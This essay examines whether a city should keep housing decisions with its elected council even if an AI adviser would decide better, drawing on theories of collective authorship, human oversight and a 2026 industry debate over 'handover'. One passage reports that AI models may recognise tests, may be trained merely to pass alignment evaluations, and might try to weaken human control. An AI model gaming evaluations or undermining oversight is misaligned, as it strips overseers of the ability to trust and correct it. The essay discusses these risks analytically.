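# Human self-government as a reason to keep public decisions from AI that would decide better

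## What it means for people to author a collective decision

A group governs itself when it makes its own binding decisions, directly or through representatives. Many people defend self-government by its results, arguing that kings and boards of experts tend to govern badly or in their own interest. That defence may fail against advanced AI, which might make better laws, budgets and institutional rules than people do. Some philosophers and leaders of AI companies hold that humans should keep deciding even then, because self-government has value apart from its results. Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, argue that democracy's value cannot lie only in its good consequences, because one can easily imagine an autocracy with better ones. Opponents answer that worse laws harm people, and that those people gain little from knowing that humans wrote the laws.

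Suppose a city has an elected council and an AI adviser. For ten years the adviser has drafted its own housing policy alongside the council's, covering zoning, rents, subsidies and building sites. When the council adopted the adviser's drafts, rents rose more slowly and fewer families ended up in shelters. The council usually regretted rejecting them. Outside reviewers and most councillors agree that the adviser writes better housing policy than the council. At a public meeting, a resident asks whether the council should still decide.

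Philosophers have described cases much like this one. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru whose policies are so good that politicians start copying them. When a politician departs from Landru's advice and things go badly, outraged citizens hold a referendum that gives Landru all future policy decisions. Lovett and Zuehl imagine an algorithm, written by a reliable deity, that takes in a society's current conditions and returns perfectly just laws. Slater's case is more realistic because the public in it demands the change.

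A housing code is a collective decision because the council makes it in the name of the city and it binds everyone who lives there, including any landlord who campaigned against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines collective decisions this way and applies the idea to families, firms and associations as well as states, so a university's budget counts too. By contrast, a tenant who asks an AI which flat to rent is making a private decision and can ignore the advice.

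If the council let the adviser's housing drafts become law without a vote, it would have delegated one policy, whereas a handover is the deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes people after a handover as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and asks where most of humanity would have consented to the handover. A city whose councillors stop reading the drafts before they sign them does not meet this definition, because the transfer is not deliberate, though residents might find it hard to tell the difference.

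On one view, the residents stand to lose authorship. People author a collective decision when they make it and others can credit it to them. Even if the adviser's code matched, clause for clause, what the residents would have voted for, they would not have authored it, because they did not bring it about. Lovett and Zuehl hold that a decision must express people's intentions, meaning that it must come about because of those intentions and in the right sort of way. People might still not be authors if a third party kept arranging the world so that their shared intentions came true.

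Slater makes a similar point with an office assistant who orders new furniture unasked. The assistant wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have placed the same order a week later. If the employer had told the assistant to handle such things, the assistant would do no wrong, but the employer may still feel that something is missing because they didn't make the decision. A city that voted once to let the adviser govern would be in the same position as the employer who delegated.

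No resident controls the city's housing code, and a single vote almost never changes a result, so Lovett and Zuehl explain a whole city's authorship as joint authorship. Two people who agree to paint their house blue, and then paint it, jointly author its colour even if neither would have done it alone. On their working account, people share an intention when each aims for the group to do the thing, each has a plan to contribute that fits with the others' plans, and most are disposed to do their part if and only if they think enough others will do theirs. A vote for the winning side is then one of many partial causes of the outcome, which Lovett and Zuehl think is enough to give the voter a share in its authorship. Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher whom they answer, doubts that merely having a say in a choice is a kind of autonomy.

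### Five roles a human can keep

Deciding involves several jobs, and the city could keep some of them while giving up others, so the question of whether the council should "still decide" is too coarse.

| Role | What the council does | What it leaves to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Settles which problems come up this year and which kinds of solution are open for discussion | Working out the proposals |
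| Choosing among options | Picks one of several finished codes | Writing the options |
| Approving a proposal | Votes yes or no on one code, which has no force until the vote | Everything up to the vote |
| Vetoing a proposal | Stops a code that would otherwise take effect | Everything, unless the council objects |
| Removing the decider | Replaces the adviser or switches it off | Every particular decision |

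Political scientists have long thought agenda-setting among the most powerful of these jobs. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) builds on E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and on Robert Dahl, who held that the people must control what comes up for decision. One of its examples is Chauncey Depew, a New York senator when state legislatures still chose US senators. A constitutional amendment for popular election was gaining momentum. On the usual reading, Depew slowed it by tying it to federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Everyone kept their vote, but the bundling prevented, for a time, the simple vote on popular election that much of the public would have wanted. Popular election came later, with the Seventeenth Amendment. An adviser that decided which housing questions reached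 the council could also, without overruling anybody, prevent a vote that much of the public wanted.

The value of choosing among options depends on the options. Lovett and Zuehl remark that someone facing five hundred nearly identical brands of cereal is in a poor position to author their breakfast. A council choosing among three housing codes that differ only in their parking rules would be in no better position. The power of approval differs from a veto when the council does not act. A council that never meets blocks every proposal if its approval is required, but none if it holds only a veto. Removal is the role that voters in a representative democracy know best, since they elect and dismiss councillors far more often than they vote on a housing code.

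Slater thinks something like approval can be enough. On this view, AI drafting need not undermine a community's autonomy if the community understands the explanation for a policy and can authorise it, perhaps by a vote. This is compatible with Lovett and Zuehl's claim that approving is not authoring, because by approving they mean liking what one gets, whereas a vote that gives a policy its legal force is one of the policy's causes. The idea of a people that only approves is also not new. Carpenter notes that James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both designed ideal republics in which the people voted on proposals made by another body. Still, residents who can only accept or reject a finished text have a smaller part in it than residents who decided what it would be about.

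Engineers have a similar scheme for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking their own actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks five user roles from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of such agents, uses the same scale. In ARC, the agent consults an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor. By that description, a council of observers would hold none of the five roles in the table. The scale fits one user with one request better than it fits a public, but one of its premises also applies to the city. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult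 its user before each action. The adviser's skill therefore does not determine which roles the council should give up.

### Three senses of "decides better"

When residents say that the adviser decides better, they may mean that it predicts more accurately how many homes a rezoning will produce, what will happen to rents and who will have to move. They may mean that everyone, including the tenant, the homeowner and the builder, would prefer the adviser's code to the council's, each judging by what they themselves want. Or they may mean that the adviser's policy comes closer to what justice requires of the city, whatever its residents think. Philosophers call such a moral standard procedure-independent, because it determines which decision is right regardless of how anyone reached it.

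Writers on the subject mean different things when they grant that AI would decide "better". Lovett and Zuehl stipulate that their algorithm produces just laws, but nothing in the example requires people to like those laws. Slater separates responsiveness (how well policy follows the public's values and goals) from good governance (how good the policy is objectively), and supposes that Landru would do well on both. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, a defence of human-led research, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than scientists, but leave open whether it would act on human values.

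People who want different things may agree only about the facts. Suppose a homeowner wants the street to stay as it is and a tenant wants a lower rent. Both can compare the adviser's forecasts with later rents, and both may concede that it forecasts better than any councillor. But a plan for apartment towers serves the tenant's aim and defeats the homeowner's, and a more accurate forecast only makes that clearer. Calling the plan best overall requires first deciding how much each person's aims should count, which is a large part of what they disagree about. The claim that the adviser has better moral judgement is even harder to establish between them. Unlike a forecast, a judgement about what homeowners owe to tenants can't be checked against an index, and a homeowner who finds the plan unjust will take it as evidence against the adviser's moral judgement. Anyone who denies that there is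 a correct moral standard will reject the claim outright.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) draws much the same line for government agencies. It argues that trade-offs between values need a democratic legitimation that technical systems cannot supply, however capable they are, and it warns of "values laundering", in which a system resolves such a trade-off while appearing neutral. The line is not always clear. Heidari and Mohseni point out that choices of method can involve value judgements, such as how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences. A forecast of "affordable" homes likewise depends on how someone has defined "affordable".

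So there is good reason to doubt that the adviser is better in every sense, and that doubt is a respectable ground for keeping the council. But an argument from the worth of self-government can't rely on that doubt, because it has to hold even if the adviser is better on all three counts. Heidari and Mohseni try to make such an argument. They argue that even if an AI could forecast every election without error, people would still have to vote, because a result has authority only when citizens have debated the matter and cast their ballots. They add that a community partly works out what it cares about by deliberating, so a perfect forecast of its choice would skip the process that gives the choice its authority.

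### Results, and value apart from results

Instrumentalism is the view that a way of deciding is justified only by the quality of its results. The view is most plausible in cases like stocking a corner shop. If software can order the milk with less waste and fewer empty shelves than the manager, the software should do the ordering, and nobody loses anything. An instrumentalist about government thinks that writing a housing code differs from ordering milk in its stakes and difficulty, but that only the quality of the results can justify the choice of who decides in either case.

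An instrumentalist could still favor the council over the adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several benefits claimed for democracy, including that it takes a wider range of interests into account and that citizens become more active and thoughtful by taking part. If the residents became passive under the adviser, an instrumentalist could count that against it. But if the adviser still produced better results overall after all such effects were counted, the instrumentalist would have no reason left to keep the council.

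Non-instrumental value is the value something has apart from what it brings about. Lovett and Zuehl illustrate it with the choice of a partner. It is valuable to be with someone you chose rather than someone a lottery assigned to you, and not only because you are likely to choose better than a lottery would. They say the same of careers, and then of political life. Their example of a legislative algorithm is meant to isolate this value. In it, the laws are perfect and everyone is equally powerless, so neither bad results nor unequal power can explain the sense that something is missing.

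The private example is easier to accept than the political one, because a badly chosen partner is mostly the chooser's own problem, whereas a bad housing code puts other people out of their homes. Lovett and Zuehl grant that there are weighty reasons to install the algorithm in a society as unjust as the present one. Even if self-government has non-instrumental value, how much it counts is still an open question. Few theorists on the other side of the question deny that results matter. For anyone who accepts that self-government and results both matter, the resident's question at the public meeting is how much worse the council's policy may be before it ought to give way.

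### The public dispute of late 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was imminent, so the possibility that AI would decide better was no longer remote. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. Mills contrasted these remarks with the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, where some staff reportedly favour ceding authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases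 over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decided worse. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported Amodei's reply, made the same day, that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up self-determination or legitimacy. On 1 December, Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society. On 5 December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover.

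These exchanges draw on four broad answers to the resident's question. Defenders of collective autonomy would keep the council because it makes the residents joint authors of the rules they live under. Others would keep it for the sake of equality, or of freedom from domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, whether or not it does. Instrumentalists would give the decision to whoever or whatever makes it best. An older form of this view supported epistocracy, rule by those who know most. In a middle position, the residents decide how much they care about low rents, quiet streets and room for newcomers, and the adviser writes the code that best fits those priorities.

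## How keeping the decision differs from catching mistakes

Lawmakers write most rules that keep a human beside an AI system in the hope that the human will catch its mistakes, rather than to protect self-government. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) defines oversight roughly as monitoring a system, detecting its failures and flagging inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. On this view, it is odd to keep the council in charge of housing once the adviser makes fewer mistakes than the council does.

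There are other reasons to want a human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an algorithmic decision. One is to correct errors. Another is to justify the decision by giving the people affected reasons that they can accept or contest. A third is to protect dignity, on the argument that a machine reduces people to their data when it settles something important about them, and that a human decider treats them with more respect. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the result, in court if necessary. Other roles include slowing the system down and saving the human's job.

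Authorship is not on Crootof and colleagues' list, which they call illustrative rather than exhaustive. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, which partly explains the omission. A clerk who reviews a tenant's application for a rent subsidy can correct an error or explain a refusal, but can't give the city's residents authorship of the rule about who qualifies. Dignity and justification are mainly for the tenant, whereas authorship is for everyone in whose name the city made the rule. A tenant could get a courteous explanation from a human official even if no resident had any part in making the rule.

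Crootof and colleagues point out that different roles call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but needs no power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb the blame, needs no power at all. By the same reasoning, authorship requires that the residents' intentions shape the rule, but not that anyone recheck each application.

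### When review stops helping

Suppose the adviser rules on every application for a rent subsidy, and a clerk reviews each ruling. An applicant either qualifies or doesn't. Let *e* be the share of rulings that the adviser gets wrong. The clerk reverses a share *h* of the wrong rulings and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong ruling makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong. Review therefore removes *he* errors per application and adds *f*(1 − *e*), for a net gain of

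*he* − *f*(1 − *e*).

This is positive only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*h* + *f*).

Suppose the clerk catches 60% of the wrong rulings and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. The break-even error rate is then 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. The table shows the results of these invented figures for 1,000 applications.

| Adviser's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the clerk fixes | Errors the clerk adds | Errors after review |
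|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 7.7% | 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 50 | about 54 |

When the adviser errs in 20% of cases, review removes 80 errors. When it errs in 1%, review adds about 44. The clerk reviews no worse in the last row than in the first, but there are few wrong rulings left to correct and many right ones that the clerk can overturn by mistake.

Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. It also notes the irony that developers build many of these systems to outdo the same human experts who end up supervising them. Reviewers can also trust a system too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an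 AI's wrong answer. A reviewer whose judgment shifts toward the system's answer in this way has a low *h*, and one who signs without reading has an *h* of zero.

Even a mediocre human reviewer helps when a system is bad enough. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fraud findings made this way were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much the reviewers helped. But when 93% of findings are wrong, a reviewer does more harm than good only if they are more than thirteen times as likely to reverse a right finding as a wrong one. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every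 fraud determination.

A more careful clerk lowers the break-even rate but doesn't eliminate it. If the clerk mistakenly reversed only 1% of right rulings, review would correct more errors than it introduced until the adviser's error rate fell to about 1.6%. But the errors that remain in a very good system may be subtle, and if the clerk caught only a fifth of those while still reversing 5% of right rulings, the break-even rate would rise to 20%.

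The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is its weakest assumption. With the original figures and an error rate of 1%, review would still be worth having if each error the clerk fixed did more than about eight times as much damage as each one the clerk added. So a human check on decisions that could cause a disaster may be worth keeping many years longer than a check on rent subsidies. If the AI keeps improving, though, even that check will eventually do more harm than good, unless the human never reverses a right decision. The reviewer also doesn't have to be human. A second AI would be better at correcting errors if it caught more of the adviser's mistakes than the clerk did and reversed fewer right rulings.

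Authorship doesn't expire in this way, because it doesn't depend on error rates. If the residents' votes brought about the rule on who gets a subsidy, the residents are its authors, however much better the adviser's own rule would have been. Rejecting good advice may well do them more harm as the adviser improves, and at some point the harm may be too great. But if they then handed over the decision, they would lose their authorship, whereas a city that dismisses a clerk who adds errors loses nothing that the clerk was there to provide.

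### Where each purpose puts people

When people are there to correct errors, they are placed wherever the AI is weakest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a design in which a human makes the choice only when the system has more than one output left. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate. In the subsidy scheme, the clerk would review cases like the fisherman who earns a year's income in three months, or the grandmother raising children who aren't legally hers. Once the adviser handled these cases well, the clerk would move on to others or no longer be needed.

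On the authorship view, a city's residents should choose its goals. They would decide how much to spend on subsidies, whether a family with children should come before an elderly tenant, and whether to have subsidies at all. They should decide these questions even if the adviser is also very good at answering them.

Engineers and regulators have terms for some of these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The position over the loop looks most like authorship, but if the company that built the adviser set its objectives, a human would hold that position and the residents would still have authored nothing. The position is also poorly suited to correcting errors, since someone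 who looks only at overall performance learns late about harm to individuals. A city that wanted both authorship and error correction would need the council to set the rule and, for as long as review helped, the clerk to review the applications.

Success at catching mistakes can even make it harder for people to keep the decision. Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that in an ideal system of review, people would follow an algorithm's accurate outputs and override the rest. This would still not prevent the harm done by an algorithm that expands surveillance or entrenches inequity, and some critics object to facial recognition even when it is accurate. Green adds that good quality control makes it harder to argue that an agency should not use the algorithm at all. In the same way, an excellent clerk might make the subsidy scheme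 look so well run that nobody asked again whether the city wanted it.

### Why the purposes are easy to confuse today

At present these purposes mostly support the same policy of keeping people in charge of important decisions, so few people have to say which one they have in mind, and legislators often don't. Crootof and colleagues find a mixture of corrective and dignitary aims behind the human oversight rule in the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The purposes would lead to different policies if someone could show that an AI decides better than people and does so safely. Nobody can yet show this for the most capable systems.

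The best recent evidence concerns Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

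Reassurance of this kind lasts only while the models are limited. The city's residents are asking about an adviser that outperforms every councillor, and they learn little about it from the fact that a weaker model could not do catastrophic harm. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its second review, published in November, on the danger that AI might speed up AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

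Other companies face the same difficulty. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether stronger AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its own assessment, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

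The city's ten years of experience show that the adviser writes good housing policy when a council decides whether its drafts become law. That experience is much weaker evidence of what the adviser would do without the council, so it does not solve this problem. A resident who cares only about results therefore has a good reason to keep the council for now, and would vote the same way as a neighbour who cares about authorship.

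### Whether authorship is a hedge in disguise

A sceptic may suspect that these two residents have the same reason. On this view, people who talk about the worth of self-government are really afraid that the AI has the wrong values. Because they can't check, they keep the decision as a precaution and call this "authorship". People do disguise their reasons for wanting a human involved. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that the system needs them to catch errors. If the sceptic is right, people who are worried about errors claim instead to be defending a principle.

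If the sceptic is right, the case from authorship lapses when the case for the clerk does. A precaution against bad values is a form of review, so the same arithmetic applies. The error rate becomes the rate at which the AI misjudges what matters, and *f* becomes the rate at which voters overrule it when it has judged well. Majorities have voted for many unjust laws, so we can't assume that *f* is small.

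The obvious way to test whether keeping the decision matters apart from catching mistakes is to imagine an AI that makes none. Lovett and Zuehl imagine an infallible legislative algorithm and still think that people living under it would lack something. Crootof and colleagues write that in criminal sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than a judge, considerations of dignity and justification might favor keeping the judge in a central role. They call that supposition "an immense if", which points to a weakness in the test. Nobody has ever lived under an infallible lawmaker, and readers may keep doubting the algorithm even when asked to assume it is infallible. Their sense that something is missing is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that authorship matters.

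Suppose a panel of foreign judges had a better record than the residents at spotting unjust laws, and offered to veto any bad housing code the adviser wrote. Someone who wants only protection against bad values should prefer the panel to a vote of the residents. A person who cares about authorship would still object, because even wise vetoes would not make the code the residents' own. Both attitudes are coherent and they lead to different choices, so authorship is a reason separate from error correction. It is harder to tell which attitude motivates a particular person, and many people probably have some of each.

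Some worries about values aren't worries about error, so the sceptic's account doesn't cover them. If Heidari and Mohseni are right that a community partly works out what it cares about by deliberating, then some questions have no right or wrong answer until the residents have talked. Whether the city should remain a place of small houses and gardens might be one of them. But discussion can't settle whether a code will put families in shelters, and many questions are like that.

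Two councillors who vote against letting the adviser write the housing code may also differ in what would change their minds. One is hedging against the risk that the adviser has bad values, and would switch sides if independent evaluators could show that its values were sound and would stay sound. No test result would persuade the other, who might still give way if the council's mistakes left too many families homeless. Only the second councillor's position depends on self-government being valuable in itself, and that councillor has to explain what the value is.

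## The case from collective autonomy

The councillor who would keep the housing decision whatever the tests showed can argue that people are free under law only if they make the law. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made this argument in *The Social Contract* (1762). People need a common power to protect them, but that power can also force them to obey, and someone who must obey seems to have lost their freedom. Rousseau's solution was that the people who obey the laws should also make them. A landlord who pays a fine under a code the residents made together is then obeying a decision he took part in, rather than a master. For related reasons, Rousseau also denied that a people could give away its sovereignty.

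Immanuel Kant agreed that freedom means giving oneself the law, but his test for lawmakers is little help to the councillor. Kant asked them to pass only laws to which a whole people could have agreed. He thought a law that met this test was just even if the people would have refused it at the time. The adviser might apply that test better than any council. Authorship can therefore be a reason for keeping the decision only if it is something the residents actually do.

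The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas comes closer to this in *Between Facts and Norms* (1999), which reflects on his earlier book of the same name. He writes that people are autonomous under law only insofar as they can understand themselves, in exercising their civic rights, as authors of the norms they have to obey. Residents who merely would have agreed with the adviser's code haven't exercised any civic rights. But Habermas also holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion, and an AI might be very good at finding norms that meet this condition.

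Habermas thinks lawmakers can't know which similarities between cases matter until the people concerned have argued in public about what they need and why. Suppose a housing code gives families priority for large flats, and three nurses who share a home and are raising one nurse's child apply as a family. On his view, lawmakers need that public argument to judge whether the nurses' case is relevantly like a married couple's. But this is an argument about knowledge, and an AI adviser that interviewed every household at length might gain that knowledge without a public debate.

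### Ruled well by someone else

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political philosopher Anna Stilz examines the value of self-government by asking why colonies were entitled to independence. Part of the answer is that many colonial rulers were brutal. In the Congo, King Leopold's officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber. But most people would think that colonial subjects could still object to a reformed colonial government that protected everyone's basic rights. Stilz argues that this is because people have an interest in being "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them.

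Having a vote doesn't fully satisfy that interest. Stilz imagines that France annexed Libya in 2011, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same rights as other French citizens. The Libyans could still reasonably want their own country back, as the Irish did while they were electing members to the British Parliament. Stilz concludes that a government must protect its citizens' basic rights, and that citizens must, by and large, affirm their institutions as a shared project. She adds that if her department voted on whom to hire and the dean overruled the vote, she would feel disrespected even if the dean imposed the candidate she preferred. An adviser that overruled the council would be in the dean's position, even if residents liked its code.

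The comparison with colonies is imperfect, because colonial rulers were other people who treated their subjects as inferiors, and much of the wrong of colonial rule may lie in that treatment. Stilz's conditions would also permit some kinds of rule by AI. She holds that people can authentically affirm institutions that are not fully democratic if they are free to form and express dissenting views. The adviser's rule might meet her conditions in a city whose residents freely and widely affirmed it.

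In a later paper, *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) bases self-determination on each person's interest in avoiding "alien coercion", or coercion unrelated to the judgments, priorities and values of the people subject to it. She voted for John Kerry in 2004 but believed that whoever won under the constitution should take office, so George W. Bush's presidency was not alien to her in the way that one imposed by an invading army would have been. A resident who accepted the adviser as the proper source of housing law could say much the same about its decisions. Stilz's argument is therefore again strong against imposing an AI ruler on people who reject it, but weaker when they accept it.

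Lovett and Zuehl think accounts of this kind miss part of the value of self-government because they treat it as protection against something bad. They argue that only agents can coerce, so protection from coercion can't explain what people would lose under their imagined legislative algorithm. This argument is doubtful, since the bailiff who evicts a tenant under the algorithm's law is a person. But their larger point doesn't depend on it. They think citizens want a part in making their laws for the same kind of reason that people want to choose their own careers.

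### One vote among many

Niko Kolodny's objection is aimed at exactly this comparison between a career and a law. It runs in three steps.

1. To be autonomous about something is for it to be up to oneself. A woman who becomes a nurse is autonomous about her career because she would have had a different one if she had chosen differently.
2. In a large vote, the result isn't up to any one voter. It would almost always have been the same if that person had voted the other way or stayed at home.
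3. So voting doesn't make anyone autonomous about the result.

A simple model shows how little influence one voter has. Suppose 100,000 other residents vote on the housing code, and each is as likely to vote for it as against it. The chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about √(2/(π × 100,000)), or one in 400. If each is 51% likely to vote for the code, the chance falls to roughly one in 200 billion. Real electorates are less predictable than this, which raises the chance, but not nearly enough to give any one voter control over the result.

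Giving one resident more power would not solve the problem, because if the housing code were up to her, it would not be up to anyone else. Kolodny concludes that democracy's value must instead lie in preventing some people from becoming the social inferiors of others. If he is right, a resident can't complain that the adviser has taken away her autonomy over the code, because she never had any.

Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls the result, but deny that authorship always requires control. When a jazz quartet plays a song well, no single player controls the performance, yet all four are its authors. The same can be true of a firm with thousands of partners who work out a strategy together and each carry out part of it. Control matters when a person is the sole author of something, such as a career. Joint authors instead need the result to express an intention they share.

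Critics have a good test for whether joint authorship is a form of autonomy. If a person's fellow citizens voted on whom she should marry, and she had a vote too, she would be a joint author of her marriage whenever her side won, yet she would plainly have lost some autonomy. Lovett and Zuehl reply that she would often be on the losing side, and that even when she won she could easily have lost. People want secure authorship, and sole authorship is more secure. This is a fair reply, but a citizen's joint authorship of a housing code is insecure in the same way. Joint authorship therefore looks like a weaker good than choosing one's own spouse, and its main attraction in politics is that everyone can have some of it at once.

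The account also leaves out some of the people whom the law binds. Residents who voted against the code did not author it, though Lovett and Zuehl point out that losers can still share in authoring the broad character of policy. For example, Britons who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can jointly author its existence. People who have lost every vote have little of this authorship to lose, so handing decisions to AI would take less of it from them than from people who usually win.

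Lovett and Zuehl argue that sharing authorship with 300 million people need not leave each person with almost none. In their view, a person's authorship depends on how much the shared intention influences policy, provided that the person contributes something to that intention. Sharing an intention more widely may even make it more powerful. On this account, if the residents' shared aims accounted for only a little of what was in the code, and the adviser's choices accounted for the rest, every resident would have less authorship than before, however many of them voted.

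### What makes a crowd an author

Lovett and Zuehl adapt an account by Michael Bratman, who showed how people such as the two house painters can share an intention without a group mind. Bratman was thinking of small groups, and also required that the members' aims and plans be common knowledge among them. Lovett and Zuehl drop that requirement because an electorate could never meet it. *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld 2018) also applies Bratman's account to citizens.

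Stilz uses a looser account by Christopher Kutz, in which people act together when each sees their own act as part of something they are all doing, as a taxpayer might. Far more citizens meet this condition than meet Bratman's. But residents who willingly paid their taxes and obeyed the housing code would still meet it if the adviser made all the rules, so Kutz's account can't explain what they would lose.

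Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), defend a different idea, that some groups are agents in their own right. A company or a court can have beliefs and aims and act on them, if it is organised so that its judgments are consistent. Majority voting doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose three councillors agree that the city should cap rents if, and only if, rents are too high and a cap would not deter builders.

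| | Rents are too high | A cap would not deter builders | The city should cap rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a cap and rejects the cap. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of judgments if it lets members hold any consistent views, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only members' views on that proposition. The council could avoid inconsistency by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows, but it would then adopt a cap that two of its three members oppose.

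A group that reasons well may therefore hold a view that most of its members reject. Lovett and Zuehl do not base self-government on such an agent, which they call "The People", because they find it a mystery how its autonomy would benefit the individuals in it. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, likewise holds that claims belong to individuals, not collectives. The AI adviser is a further reason to take their position. A city that used it to keep its judgments consistent and act on them might become a more effective agent than before, even though no resident had any part in what the city did. Anyone who values self-government for the residents' sake should prefer an account based on the residents' own intentions.

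### Which conditions fail if an AI decides

Lovett and Zuehl hold that joint authorship requires more than a shared intention. The table shows how their main conditions apply to a city where the adviser's codes become law without a vote.

| Condition for joint authorship | When the adviser makes the law |
|---|---|
| The residents share an aim | May hold, since most may want lower rents |
| Each plans to contribute, and will do so if enough others will | Fails, because there is nothing to contribute to making the code |
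| Their shared intention causes the law in the normal way | Fails, even if the code is what they wanted |
| They have several options they find acceptable and importantly different, and can coordinate on them | Fails, unless they can organise to change the code |
| Their aims are their own and not a product of manipulation | Depends on how they came to have them |

The coordination condition rules out some cases of willing cooperation. When the US Army helped to liberate France, privates and generals presumably shared the goal, and the privates did much of the work. But the privates couldn't have decided together to invade Belgium instead, because anyone who tried to organise this would have faced a court martial. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that soldiers have little self-rule. Residents who liked the adviser's code and followed it willingly would be in a similar position if they had no way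 to get a different one.

Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies in which elders make the decisions but hold power only as long as the community supports them. The people there author the elders' rule, but they author the elders' decisions only if they also influence those decisions. Similarly, residents who could dismiss the adviser but had no say in the city's codes would author the adviser's role but not the codes.

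Lovett and Zuehl also oppose choosing legislators by lottery. Supporters of lotteries say that other citizens would have voted the same way if they had been chosen and well informed. Lovett and Zuehl answer that policy must come from what people actually intend, not from what they would intend in other circumstances, so an AI that correctly predicted the people's choice and enacted it would not make the people its authors either.

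Elected representatives meet this standard because voters can pick candidates who share their views and punish those who stray. An AI adviser that residents steered and disciplined in the same way seems to meet it as well as a council does. Someone who wanted to rule out AI lawmakers altogether would need a stricter standard. Reiter, in *The Authorship Principle*, defines democracy as the shared capacity of those who live under laws to take part in making them, and holds that people whom a law doesn't affect should have no binding power over it. That would exclude the adviser, which pays no rent and so isn't affected by a law on rents. But Reiter also thinks that elected representation separates citizens from lawmaking, so he would say that the residents had already lost much of their authorship to the council.

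### Whether voters author policy now

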